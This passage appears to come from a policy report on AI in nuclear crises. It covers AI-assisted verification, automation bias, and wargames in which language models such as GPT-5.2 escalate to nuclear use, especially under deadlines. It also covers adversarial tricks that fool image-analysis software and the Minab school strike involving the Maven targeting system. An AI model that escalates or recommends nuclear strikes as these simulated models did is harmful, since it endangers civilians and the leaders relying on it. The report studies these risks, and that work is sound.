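A check reassures a rival only if the rival believes the result. Vaynman uses the term "demonstrable control" for a state's ability to prove exactly what its monitoring equipment collects. A fixed camera offers a good deal of it because both sides can agree on the camera's direction and resolution. A human inspector offers less because nobody can fully control where he looks or prove what he remembers. She rates AI very low on demonstrable control because governments keep their algorithms secret and even the people who build a neural network cannot fully explain its results. A host could not rule out that a camera using AI to check for weapons in a hangar was also analyzing how to break into it. She concludes that, on balance, AI makes arms agreements less likely.

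That judgment may be too pessimistic for some tasks today. Vaynman assumed that each side would keep its best software secret, but both could now download the same open model, run it on the same commercial images and compare the answers without revealing their own satellites or AI. This would work for counting bombers in the open but would be much harder for warheads. The designers of the Chinese detector needed data from real warheads that they could not disclose, and no foreign government could check how they had trained it.

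Joint testing would have to start well before a crisis. The two sides could each build mock bases with real and dummy aircraft, then run the software on them without labeling which aircraft were real. Each team would also try to fool the software. Vaynman describes how stickers on a road sign can make a program misidentify it, and a government could try similar tricks with tarpaulins on a runway. The teams would record how often the software missed a real change and how often it reported one that had not happened, in snow, fog and clear weather. They would then lock the tested version so that neither side could alter it without the other knowing. The software should also give an estimate of its uncertainty, as Oak Ridge National Laboratory researchers propose for software that counts buildings.

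Sharing the software lets each government privately test its camouflage against its own copy until something works. *The emerging AI battlespace* (He, 2026) deals with this kind of attack on the AI analysis of satellite images. Each side would therefore want to keep its own analysts and secret tools as a second check. If the shared tool showed all the bombers in place and the secret one did not, a government would have to decide whether to raise the matter and reveal what it could see.

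## AI advice to leaders: evidence from people and from simulated crises

Early photographs gave Kennedy six days to deliberate in October 1962, but the time helped only because he and his advisers used it to question their first ideas. In a future crisis, some of a leader's advice may come from a decision-support system. Many of the newest systems use large language models, programs such as ChatGPT that write text by predicting likely next words. A leader could ask one what a rival will do, or which response carries the least risk. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) notes that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. For now, AI is therefore more likely to influence such a decision than to make it.

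Some researchers have tested how people use advice from a machine, and others have put language models in charge of imaginary countries. Very few have tested how experienced decision-makers use AI advice in a simulated crisis.

### What an AI adviser could add

Military staffs normally work out several possible plans, called courses of action, before the commander picks one. According to a 2023 handbook from the US Army's Center for Army Lessons Learned, the commander can tell the staff to prepare only one when time is extremely short. This is the fastest way to plan, but the commander then has no other plan to compare it with. Software could combine data on terrain, weather, troops and civilians, and perhaps rank several plans in the time the staff now takes to prepare one.

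The commander would still have to choose, and would probably rely on intuition. Søren Sjøgren (2022) interviewed 30 serving and former NATO commanders and senior staff officers, who made key planning decisions through judgment, discretion and intuition. Intuition works best after years of practice with clear feedback, which is how a radiologist learns to recognize a disease at a glance. Nobody has had that much practice with nuclear crises, so leaders may need a second opinion there more than anywhere else. Because these crises are rare, developers also have few records of good and bad decisions to train the software on.

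An AI adviser could also draw a diagram of what each plan might lead to. People picture a situation in simplified form, and a diagram can show them something they have left out. On the first day of the Cuban missile crisis, for example, a diagram might have linked an air strike on the missile sites to a Soviet move against West Berlin.

Fatigue is a more ordinary problem. The Army handbook warns that commanders leave out important guidance as an operation goes on, because they are tired and short of sleep. A watch that tracks sleep and heart rate could prompt a leader to rest before a decision that can wait until morning. The data it collects would also be a target for a rival's spies.

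Marcus Holmes and Nicholas Wheeler argued in 2024 that AI should complement leaders in a nuclear crisis, not replace them. They expect its detached analysis to help a leader see the crisis as the rival sees it and find ways to step back. Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, gave Kennedy this kind of help on 27 October 1962. When Kennedy doubted that negotiation would get the missiles out of Cuba, Thompson told him that Khrushchev might agree to remove them if he could claim to have saved Cuba from invasion. Developers can train a model on far more writing about foreign leaders than Thompson could have read, but Thompson knew Khrushchev personally.

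*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article by Leo Keay for the British defense institute RUSI, makes a more ambitious case. Keay thinks policymakers should use AI to map many ways in which a war could escalate, with the harms and risks of each, and that they are wrong to ask it who will use nuclear weapons or how a war will end. He ran a language model through hundreds of simulations, including a war over Taiwan in 2030 and one between the United States, China and Russia in 2035. He gave it military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames, and required it to weigh escalation against restraint.

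Nuclear weapons usually appeared in these simulations when one side was about to lose the regional conventional war but its survival as a state was not yet in danger. Most nuclear strikes were limited, and the wars ended in stalemates, pauses or bargaining more often than in victory. If this is right, a leader who is winning should offer the rival a way out earlier than seems necessary.

### When a simulation looks like a forecast

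Keay does not present his results as predictions, but a hurried leader might take them that way. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 simulated wars end in a nuclear strike. That 30 percent is a result of the software and its instructions, and the chance in the real crisis could be much higher or lower. Another 1,000 runs would make the figure more precise but would not bring it closer to the real chance. Keay reached similar conclusions in exercises with human players. This is encouraging, but he had also used insights from such exercises to design the simulations, so the two results are not independent.

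Simulations may also exaggerate escalation. Historians and strategists write more about crises that led to war than about those that passed quietly, so a model's training data probably contain too few examples of restraint. Software could miss a gesture that a diplomat would recognize. In June 2025, after American air strikes on its nuclear sites, Iran fired missiles at a US base in Qatar and took care to avoid casualties. Analysts read this as a signal that Iran wanted to stop. A program that sorted events by the weapons involved might have recorded only a missile attack on American forces.

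If both sides use such software, their simulations could help to cause the events they describe. For example, American software might often predict a Chinese nuclear alert during naval operations near Taiwan, leading American commanders to disperse their bombers as a precaution. Chinese software might then classify the dispersal as preparation for an attack and recommend an alert, which would seem to confirm the American prediction. Phua described a similar cycle that begins with an early alarm, but this one could begin without any change in the rival's behavior. The danger is hypothetical so far. Military planners imagined the worst long before AI, but software would let them simulate it thousands of times a day and attach a number to each result.

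### Whether people give in to a machine

*AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026) argues that leaders would not follow AI blindly, because politicians have too much confidence in their own judgment to defer to a machine over the most important decision of their lives. It adds that voters would object, since only 3 percent of Americans think people should trust information from AI almost all of the time.

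Experiments give less reason for confidence, because people who say they distrust machines may still defer to one. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students monitor instruments in a simple flight simulator, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report a problem, students with the aid noticed the problem 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without it. Students with the aid also followed some of its wrong recommendations, even though they were contradicted by other instruments that the students knew to be reliable.

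Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) tested a decision closer to those made in war. Participants briefly saw images of people, judged whether they were enemies or civilians, and decided whether to fire on them. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, most participants reversed their answer, so their decisions became much less accurate.

The experiment also bears on Erskine and Miller's worry that leaders will defer more to systems that seem human. A language model's fluent answers can look like the result of careful reasoning, although the model only predicts likely text. A leader who mistakes it for a thoughtful colleague might feel less responsible for the decision. Holbrook's participants trusted the most humanlike robot only slightly more than the least humanlike one. They deferred to both, so making software seem less human would probably not reduce deference much.

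Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) ran a much larger experiment, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify whether aircraft were friendly or hostile, with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this leveled off among those who knew the most. Reliance also depended on participants' confidence in themselves, the difficulty of the task, and how good the adviser was said to be. A short briefing on AI could therefore make leaders trust it more without making them better at spotting its mistakes.

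None of these participants was chosen for command experience. Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer, surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Many future generals and admirals study there, so his sample is much closer to the people who would advise a president. He described imaginary AI systems, varied their features at random and asked how much the officers would trust each one in strategic decisions. The officers preferred systems that served nonlethal purposes, worked precisely and operated under human oversight. They also gave weight to protecting civilians and soldiers, mission success and international regulation.

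The officers' standards were sensible, but Lushenko measured what they said about trust, while the other experiments measured what people did when a machine contradicted them. The officers would not necessarily have done better than those people. Their training for such decisions might have helped, but officers also learn to act on reports from systems they cannot check themselves.

### What happens when time is short

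*From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier studies of how time affects people's use of AI advice. People who had little time to look at a problem before the AI answered relied on its suggestions more. People who had enough time after it answered evaluated the suggestions better and were less likely to follow them blindly. The studies did not involve military decisions. For their own research, Hou and colleagues interviewed 25 American emergency medical workers about their jobs.

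This suggests that, for a president with ten minutes to decide, a recommendation in the first minute could do more harm than the same recommendation in the fifth. AI Frontiers describes a related tendency for leaders to lock in on the first ideas raised. Kennedy's advisers had days to discard their first ideas, far longer than a president facing incoming missiles would have. If an AI adviser always answers first, leaders will often lock in on its suggestions.

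Emely Rosbach and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of time pressure on 28 trained pathologists, who estimated the share of tumor cells in tissue samples with and without AI advice. The advice improved their estimates overall, but in 7 percent of cases they dropped a correct estimate for a wrong one from the AI, an error known as automation bias. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, though it seemed to make them larger. The experiment was small, but it suggests that haste does not always make automation bias more common.

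Stress affects some skills more than others. Hou and colleagues cite an experiment in which paramedics treated a simulated heart patient under high stress. They still carried out the steps on their checklists, but they communicated less well, remembered less of the case and scored lower overall. Missile crews and command post staff rehearse their procedures constantly, so they would probably carry out an order correctly in a crisis. Stress would be more likely to harm the discussion before the order.

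AI advice can also use up the time it is meant to save. In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research institute, hosted a simulated crisis over Taiwan. The people playing leaders delayed their decisions while they questioned how the software had reached its recommendations. A careful leader should ask such questions. But in the illustrative missile case at the start of this report, where AI raised deliberation time from 7 minutes to 12, a president who spent four of the five extra minutes questioning the software would gain only one minute for the decision itself.

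### Language models as heads of state

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, by having each one run all eight imaginary nations in its own simulations. The models tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and the nations built up arms against each other. In rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) asked 214 national security experts to play teams of American officials in a fictional crisis with China, then had language models simulate the same discussions. The models largely agreed with the experts on broad strategy but could be more aggressive, and small changes to the scenario affected the models' choices. Even describing every simulated player as a pacifist made little difference. The game offered no nuclear options, and the experts never saw the models' advice.

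*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and a longer game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played against one another as leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One power had more nuclear weapons and the other had a larger army. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

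On every turn, both models assessed the situation and forecast the rival's next move. They then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Neither could see the other's choice until both had committed. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored these from -95 to 1,000 but showed the models only the descriptions. At nuclear levels, there was a 5 to 15 percent chance that an accident would replace the chosen action with a more violent one. Only the side that had the accident knew what had happened.

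The table shows how often each model reached the higher levels in its 14 appearances, counting its game against itself twice.

| Model | Limited nuclear use or higher | Strategic nuclear threat or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side reached the level of limited nuclear use in 95 percent of the games. AI Frontiers and much press coverage made this the main result. It is the share of games, not the share of decisions in which the models chose nuclear weapons. It may overstate actual use, because two of the levels above limited use are a threat to strike cities and a final warning.

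Nuclear threats seldom worked, with the opponent de-escalating after only 25 percent of nuclear-level actions. No model chose any of the eight options for concession or withdrawal. The mildest action they took was to return all forces to where they had started, and this made up 6.9 percent of actions.

The game's rules encouraged this behavior, which Payne finds alarming. On each turn, the side that had escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. A concession therefore lost ground automatically and could not win anything in return. Several scenarios also included warnings that backing down would cost the leader allies or invite new challenges. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962, by contrast, ended through concessions. Khrushchev withdrew his missiles, while Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and privately agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

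### GPT-5.2 with and without a deadline

GPT-5.2 changed the most sharply of any model in the tournament. Nine of the 21 games had no deadline apart from a general limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and if neither side had won outright by the deadline, the side holding more territory won.

| GPT-5.2 | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Appearances | 6 | 8 |
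| Reached limited nuclear use or higher | 17% | 100% |
| Median of its most escalatory choice in each game | 175 | 900 |
| Record against other models | 0 wins, 4 losses | 6 wins, 2 losses |

A score of 175 means moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, and a score of 900 falls between threatening an enemy's cities and giving a final warning. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars came from accidents. The model had chosen the final warning in one game and several limited strikes in the other, but the simulation changed each choice to an attack on cities.

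Chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference, even in so few games. GPT-5.2 reached limited nuclear use or higher in 9 of its 14 appearances. If deadlines had no effect and the appearances were independent, the chance that all eight with deadlines would be among those nine is:

C(9, 8) ÷ C(14, 8) = 9 ÷ 3,003 ≈ 0.003

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Two of the appearances came from a single game of GPT-5.2 against itself, so the appearances were not fully independent and the true figure is somewhat higher.

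The deadline may still not be the cause, because the games with deadlines also had different stories. In one, the leader learned that whoever struck first would probably survive and that success required "decisive nuclear action." In another, the leader's government was threatened with destruction, and the leader was told that all options must be considered. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the stories.

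The most useful case is a contest over mining permits, because it involved no threat to national survival. The permits expired after 15 turns, and the side with more territory would win them all. GPT-5.2 still reached the level of limited nuclear use or higher in both games it played in this scenario. It seems that a deadline that made losing final could be enough to lead the model to escalate that far, at least under rules that rewarded escalation.

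A deadline in this game also differs from having only minutes to decide in a missile attack. GPT-5.2 could reason as much on the last turn as on the first, but by then it could no longer avoid defeat by waiting. The German leaders of July 1914 felt a similar pressure from their war plan. An AI adviser might therefore give rash advice even in a slow crisis if someone told it that an opportunity was about to close.

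The models' forecasts also failed at critical moments. GPT-5.2's actions had often fallen short of its threats, and its opponents came to forecast restraint. In one game, Gemini's assessment included the point that this "crying wolf" might hide preparations for a strategic strike, but its forecast was still only a nuclear threat. GPT-5.2 then chose the final warning, which an accident turned into all-out war. A leader would need to read an adviser's whole assessment, not just its forecast, to have a chance of catching a risk like the one Gemini identified.

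### The same question five times

Jensen and colleagues, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, tested something closer to advice. They described a situation, named a real country as the decision-maker and asked the model to recommend one option from a list. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. Each of eight models answered every version of every scenario five times, with the options randomly reordered each time, giving about 380,000 responses.

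In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 percent of responses. Almost all of these were threats. Each model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 percent of responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

These rates look far lower than Payne's, partly because he counted whole games and Jensen and colleagues counted single choices. If each choice has a chance p of being nuclear, the chance of at least one nuclear choice among n is:

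1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Payne's games with deadlines lasted about 11 turns, so each contained about 22 choices. If every choice had an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, at least one side would use nuclear weapons in about 36 percent of games. A small risk in each piece of advice can therefore become a large one over a long crisis. But 36 percent is still far below 95 percent, and most of the remaining gap probably comes from Payne's rules and from each side's escalation provoking the other.

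The models often gave different answers to the same prompt when only the order of the list changed. A model's five answers all matched for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. For 24 percent, the same model recommended a nuclear option at least once and a non-nuclear option at least once. A leader who asked only once could not tell that the advice varied. Consistent advice was not always cautious, since Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers and also recommended nuclear use most often.

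The answers also depended on which country was making the decision. Averaged across the models, 31 percent of recommendations were nuclear when the decision-maker was North Korea and 10 percent when it was the United States. Some of this difference may be reasonable, since countries have different nuclear policies. The researchers closely reviewed some of the responses for China, and a quarter of those mentioned its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. But an American analyst who used such a model to predict North Korea's next move would find it hard to tell how much of the answer reflected North Korean policy and how much reflected the tone of what people write about the country.

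Jensen and colleagues also added statements that the country's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible. This raised GPT-5.2's rate of nuclear recommendations by 4.2 percentage points. Payne saw a much larger change in the same model, so alarming words alone probably do not explain his result. The prospect of certain defeat after many turns of losing ground may matter more.

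A list of options can also leave out the best advice. When the researchers repeated a small sample of prompts with "none of the above" as a choice, the models picked it in 19 percent of escalation responses. Most of the alternatives they proposed combined listed options or added conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. Kennedy's blockade was a similar compromise between bombing the missile sites and relying on diplomacy alone.

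### From playing a leader to advising one

Playing a leader is different from advising one. Payne's models had to act on every turn, and they won by gaining ground. A real adviser can recommend waiting or asking for more information, and a leader can ignore the advice, as Kennedy did when his military chiefs pressed him to bomb Cuba. Role-play can show what a model may recommend and how easily that recommendation changes, but not whether a leader would accept it or make a better decision after reading it.

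OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since these tests, and these may not behave in the same way. A government would also add its own instructions and documents, which could change a model's answers. It would have to test the exact system it planned to use, and repeat the tests after each update.

In a better experiment, researchers would give the same crisis to many teams of experienced officials. They would give AI advice to only some of the teams, and vary how much time each team had and when the advice arrived. They could then see whether the advice led teams to consider more options, notice more mistakes or simply agree sooner. Jensen and colleagues call for studies of whether models change people's decisions, and for expert answers to their scenarios as a baseline.

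The results of the simulations depend heavily on who sets the question. Payne's rules rewarded escalation, and nearly every game reached the nuclear level. Keay required his model to weigh escalation against restraint, and it mostly produced limited strikes and stalemates. In October 1962, the general planning the air strike would have asked such a system which missile sites to bomb first, while Thompson would have asked it what Khrushchev could accept.

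## Why states may use saved time to act sooner

If AI lets a military staff prepare a plan in one hour instead of six, the country's leader can spend the five saved hours finding out what a rival wants or order an attack five hours earlier. People who doubt that AI will slow crises down expect rivalry to push many leaders, even those who would prefer peace, toward attacking earlier. A leader who waits is relying on the rival to wait too. A rival with similar software has also saved five hours, and outsiders can't easily see how it is using them.

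### A game of waiting and acting

A simple game with invented payoffs illustrates how this can happen. Two states in a crisis have each saved some time. Each must choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to deliberate or act early, for example by attacking.

| | B deliberates | B acts early |
|---|---|---|
| **A deliberates** | 4 each | A gets −6, B gets 3 |
| **A acts early** | A gets 3, B gets −6 | −2 each |

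Both states like joint deliberation best, so neither would attack a rival that was certain to wait. But a state that waits while its rival attacks does worst of all. Let p be the chance, in A's judgment, that B will deliberate. A can then expect:

from deliberating: 4p − 6(1 − p) = 10p − 6

from acting early: 3p − 2(1 − p) = 5p − 2

Deliberating is worthwhile only if 10p − 6 is at least 5p − 2, so p must be at least 0.8. A leader who was 75 percent sure that the rival would wait would do slightly better by acting early. If the rival's leader thought the same, both would act early and get −2, even though each wanted to wait and thought the other probably would.

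The required confidence depends on what a state loses by waiting and what it gains by going first.

| Case | Victim's payoff | Lone early actor's payoff | Confidence needed to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | −6 | 3 | 80% |
| Survivable forces limit the victim's loss | −3 | 3 | 50% |
| AI makes early action more rewarding | −6 | 3.5 | 89% |
| Survivable forces also punish the attacker | −3 | 0 | 20% |

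Survivable forces are weapons that an enemy can't destroy in a first strike, such as missiles on hidden submarines. A state that has them loses less by waiting, and its attacker gains less because the state can retaliate. AI could have the opposite effect if it made a surprise attack more likely to succeed. If the lone attacker's payoff rose above 4, a state would prefer attacking to peace, however confident it was that the other side would wait. Several historians say Austria-Hungary had roughly this preference in July 1914.

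AI could also change the confidence itself. Satellite images of a rival's unarmed bombers might raise it from 75 to 85 percent, which would be enough in the starting case. News that the rival had bought software for planning attacks might lower it again.

Each side loses only 2 in this game when both act early, which is far too mild for a nuclear war. If each lost 5, almost as much as a state loses when it is attacked while waiting, a state would gain little by acting early, and the required confidence would fall from 80 to 50 percent. The game also leaves out the smaller steps available in a real crisis, such as dispersing bombers while an envoy is talking. The game can help explain why two governments that want peace might both hurry, but it can't be used to estimate how often they would.

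### What warning satellites made possible

Governments have faced a similar choice before. In the early 1960s the United States built large radars in Greenland, Alaska and England that could give about 15 minutes' warning of Soviet missiles coming over the Arctic. The air force mainly wanted the time to get its bombers off the ground before their bases were hit, and it could call them back if the alarm was false. From 1970 the United States also put infrared warning satellites into high orbit, which roughly doubled the warning time.

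Officers could use the extra minutes of warning from satellites to check an alarm, but those minutes also made launch on warning feasible. On Blair's modern timeline, it takes about ten minutes to send a launch order and get the missiles out of their silos. With 15 minutes of radar warning, about five would remain to assess the attack, reach the president and decide. Satellites added enough time for a short briefing and a few minutes' thought. With launch now possible, the president had to decide within minutes whether to order it, whereas a president who could not have launched in time would have had less reason to decide before the warheads landed.

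The satellites were one of several causes. The Minuteman missiles of the 1960s used solid fuel and could launch almost at once, while crews had to load liquid fuel into some earlier missiles before launch. Soviet missiles also became accurate enough to threaten American silos, which gave planners a stronger reason to want the option. The satellites also helped officers dismiss the false alarm of November 1979.

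The Soviet Union put its own early-warning satellite system into service in 1982, and the system produced Petrov's false alarm the following year. China may be the next country to plan for launching on warning. The Pentagon's 2024 report on China's military described work on satellites, radars and procedures for doing so, although China promises never to use nuclear weapons first. Software that confirmed an attack a minute or two sooner would help a Chinese leader avoid a mistake, but it would also make such a plan easier to carry out.

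### Why a secure arsenal makes waiting easier

Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania and former Pentagon official, considers both uses of the extra time in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026). He thinks faster recognition of a missile launch could "buy back time" for a leader to reason carefully instead of making a snap judgment. But he expects governments to take different risks with AI depending on how sure they are that they could retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack, known as second-strike capability.

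A country that trusts its submarines to survive an attack has little reason to adopt a warning system that is fast but sometimes fails. North Korea or Pakistan, which may fear losing its whole arsenal at once, has more reason to accept that risk. Similarly, in the game, a government that expects to lose more by waiting needs more confidence in its rival before it will wait. This weakens the case that AI would give leaders more time, because the countries with the least time to decide may be the most tempted to use it to act sooner.

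Russia fits the theory less well, because it has a large and varied arsenal but has also been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone. Horowitz suggests that Russia relies more on nuclear weapons because its other forces are weaker than America's. He also thinks authoritarian leaders may like automation because they distrust their own soldiers. He acknowledges that militaries have only begun to use AI in nuclear systems, so there is not yet enough evidence to test these ideas.

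The danger may also change as people get used to a technology. At first, they often trust it more than it deserves. After accidents, they may trust it too little, even though engineers have improved it. With more experience, their expectations come closer to what it can do. Horowitz considers the first period the most dangerous, because an officer may act on a machine's false alarm without checking it for errors. But if software correctly finds that an alarm is false and nobody believes it, leaders lose the minutes it saved. Horowitz's example of misplaced distrust comes from the American Civil War, when leading Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to better breech-loading ones. For missile warning, though, he thinks a little too much distrust could be useful.

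### How conventional war can hurry a nuclear decision

Even if governments keep AI away from their nuclear weapons, it could leave them less time to decide whether to use those weapons. Scharre and Depp told the military affairs site War on the Rocks in 2026 that nuclear AI was "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, a 2025 study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), warns that such non-nuclear uses could shorten the time for nuclear decisions.

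The first problem is that AI could speed up the fighting. Suppose a country expects to hold out for three weeks in a conventional war, but its enemy uses AI to destroy most of its air force in two days. Its leaders might then have to consider nuclear weapons before any serious negotiation had begun. Horowitz adds that a government that feared this might adopt launch on warning, or authorize officers in advance to use nuclear weapons if they lost contact with the capital. He also says the argument is open to doubt, because countries' plans for using nuclear weapons already assume that a war is going badly and that leaders have little time to decide.

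Armed forces also use some of the same equipment for conventional and nuclear war. American early-warning satellites watch for both conventional and nuclear missiles, and Russia's Iskander launcher can fire either. SIPRI describes a scenario in which one country uses AI to carry out a sophisticated cyberattack on a satellite that serves both purposes. The attacker might only want an advantage in the conventional war, but the victim could think its nuclear forces were under attack.

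Something close to this has already happened in the war in Ukraine. According to SIPRI, Ukrainian drones that used AI struck Russian bases for nuclear-capable bombers and an early-warning radar. Russia revised its nuclear doctrine in 2024 to name drones among the air attacks that might justify a nuclear response. Russia did not respond to the strikes with nuclear weapons, so damage to such equipment doesn't automatically lead to nuclear war. But Russian leaders could see that the attacks were limited and had time to think about them, which might not be the case in a faster war with the United States.

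The way a country keeps its nuclear weapons also affects how soon it could attack. India usually stores its warheads apart from its launchers, so it would need time to prepare an attack however quickly its software worked, while American and Russian missiles are ready to launch within minutes. SIPRI identifies these conditions but doesn't estimate how likely they are to lead to nuclear use or give an example of AI shortening an actual nuclear decision.

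### A thousand targets in one day

The 2026 war in Iran is better evidence of what a military does with the time AI saves. The United States and Israel began the war on 28 February. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) describes the main American software, the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built. Maven puts satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals on one screen. It then classifies possible targets, recommends weapons and drafts plans for strikes. Anthropic's Claude, which is part of Maven, ranks the targets by importance.

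The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. By 11 March it had hit 5,500, according to a Washington Post story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The same story reported that Israel was also using Maven and had carried out more than 6,000 strikes on 3,400 targets.

Commanders appear to have used much of the time they saved to attack more places sooner. Nobody can say how many targets they would have hit without Maven, since large air forces could strike quickly long before AI. But the United States chose when the war would begin, and its commanders did not have to finish their target lists before an incoming missile landed.

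One of the first day's strikes hit an elementary school in the southern city of Minab. It killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The school stood on land that had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guards naval base, but by 2016 a wall separated the two. The Intercept (2026) reported in March that American investigators had preliminarily found a "targeting error" based on long-outdated coordinates.

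The Pentagon had not published its full investigation as of late October 2026. Most of what is known about AI's role comes from unnamed officials who spoke to reporters, so it may change.

The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* reports that an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. A separate surveillance tool also detected changes that never reached the database. The Pentagon's targeting software did flag some of the intelligence as years old. Aydogan (2026), summarizing a CNN report in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, writes that commanders set those alerts aside because they wanted to move quickly. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did not want to delay the target lists significantly, according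 to Common Dreams' *US Strike on Iranian School Came After Commanders 'Bypassed Warnings'*.

Officials who spoke to Bloomberg put some of the blame on AI and some on haste, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. They said the order for an overwhelming opening attack had left less time to finalize the targets. They also said some staff at the command in charge relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. In March, former officials had already blamed people for feeding Maven outdated information.

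It is less clear whether Maven proposed the school as a target. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) says Bloomberg reported that Maven did, but the other accounts do not confirm this. The New Indian Express concludes that the published reporting does not show that AI chose the school independently. David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes a person made the final decision, though he was not part of the investigation.

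Outdated records caused similar mistakes before modern AI. In May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after the CIA misidentified the building. Military databases still listed the embassy at an address it had left years earlier. A slower process might therefore not have saved the school, though it might have given someone time to act on the alerts.

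Checking the records would probably not have taken long. If each old record took an analyst an hour, for example, a team of 50 could have checked 1,000 in 20 hours. Commanders did have a reason to hurry with some targets. They updated the records on mobile and more threatening sites first, presumably because Iran could have moved or fired the weapons there. But the naval base beside the school was a fixed site, so it would still have been there the next day.

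The Minab strike therefore supports the worry about haste, although it doesn't fit the game very well. Iran had no nuclear weapons, so fear of a first strike on American nuclear forces can't explain why commanders skipped the checks. They seem to have hurried mainly because their orders called for a huge attack at the start of the war. Optimists can point out that the same kind of software can do the checking. After the strike, Palantir built tools to re-examine old intelligence and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers might have missed, though these will help only if commanders wait for the results.

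### Finding hidden forces, and keeping them hidden

Shanahan feared that AI could expose hidden submarines and mobile launchers. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani assessed the same danger in *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*, a 2025 article in Foreign Affairs. They doubt that AI would make any country confident enough that it could destroy a major rival's whole arsenal. They worry more that governments will fear such a strike and respond with more weapons or riskier launch plans.

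Horowitz explains some of the reasons mobile launchers and submarines are hard to target. An attacker who finds a mobile launcher must send its position to a missile or an aircraft, which then has to reach the launcher. A launcher driving at 40 kilometers an hour would be 10 kilometers away after 15 minutes. Submarines are even harder to target because small underwater drones have limited power and communicate poorly through water, and an attacker would need a very large number of sensors to follow every submarine.

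A successful first strike also has to destroy almost all of the other side's launchers. If an attacker has a chance q of destroying each launcher, and the results are independent, the chance of destroying all n launchers is qⁿ. The figures below are illustrative.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance of destroying all 10 | Chance of destroying all 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | less than 0.01% |
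| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |

Better tracking is a much greater threat to a country with ten launchers than to one with fifty. SIPRI similarly expects large and varied arsenals to remain relatively secure, while smaller ones, such as those of India, North Korea and Pakistan, may become more vulnerable. Even with a 60 percent chance of destroying all ten launchers, a rival that attacked would be taking a terrible gamble, since a single surviving missile could destroy a city. But the country with ten launchers would still have to plan for such an attack.

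The assumption that launchers are found independently of one another also favors the defender. If AI identified how one launcher's crew chose its hiding places, it might find all the others too. A clever disguise could also cause it to miss every launcher.

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, expects disguises to work well. In *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023), he argues that AI can help a country both find its rival's weapons and deceive that rival. Software could design convincing decoys, create false signals or plan movements that mislead the rival's AI. Suppose a country hides its 50 launchers among 150 decoys that look the same. An attacker who can't tell them apart must strike all 200, or accept that some real launchers will probably survive.

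On this view, AI could make waiting safer because each side would doubt that a first strike could succeed. But deception would also interfere with the verification that might calm a crisis. A rival that saw 20 launchers leave their base would not know whether they were real. If it assumed the worst, it could mistake decoys meant to protect missiles for preparations to attack.

Leaders' beliefs about tracking matter at least as much as what the technology can do. A government might claim in peacetime that it can follow every enemy submarine, perhaps to impress voters or win a larger budget. A rival that believed the claim would have a reason to act early even if the claim were false. The rival couldn't test it by asking for proof, and the government couldn't disprove it without revealing what its sensors had missed.

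### Whether AI would make wars longer

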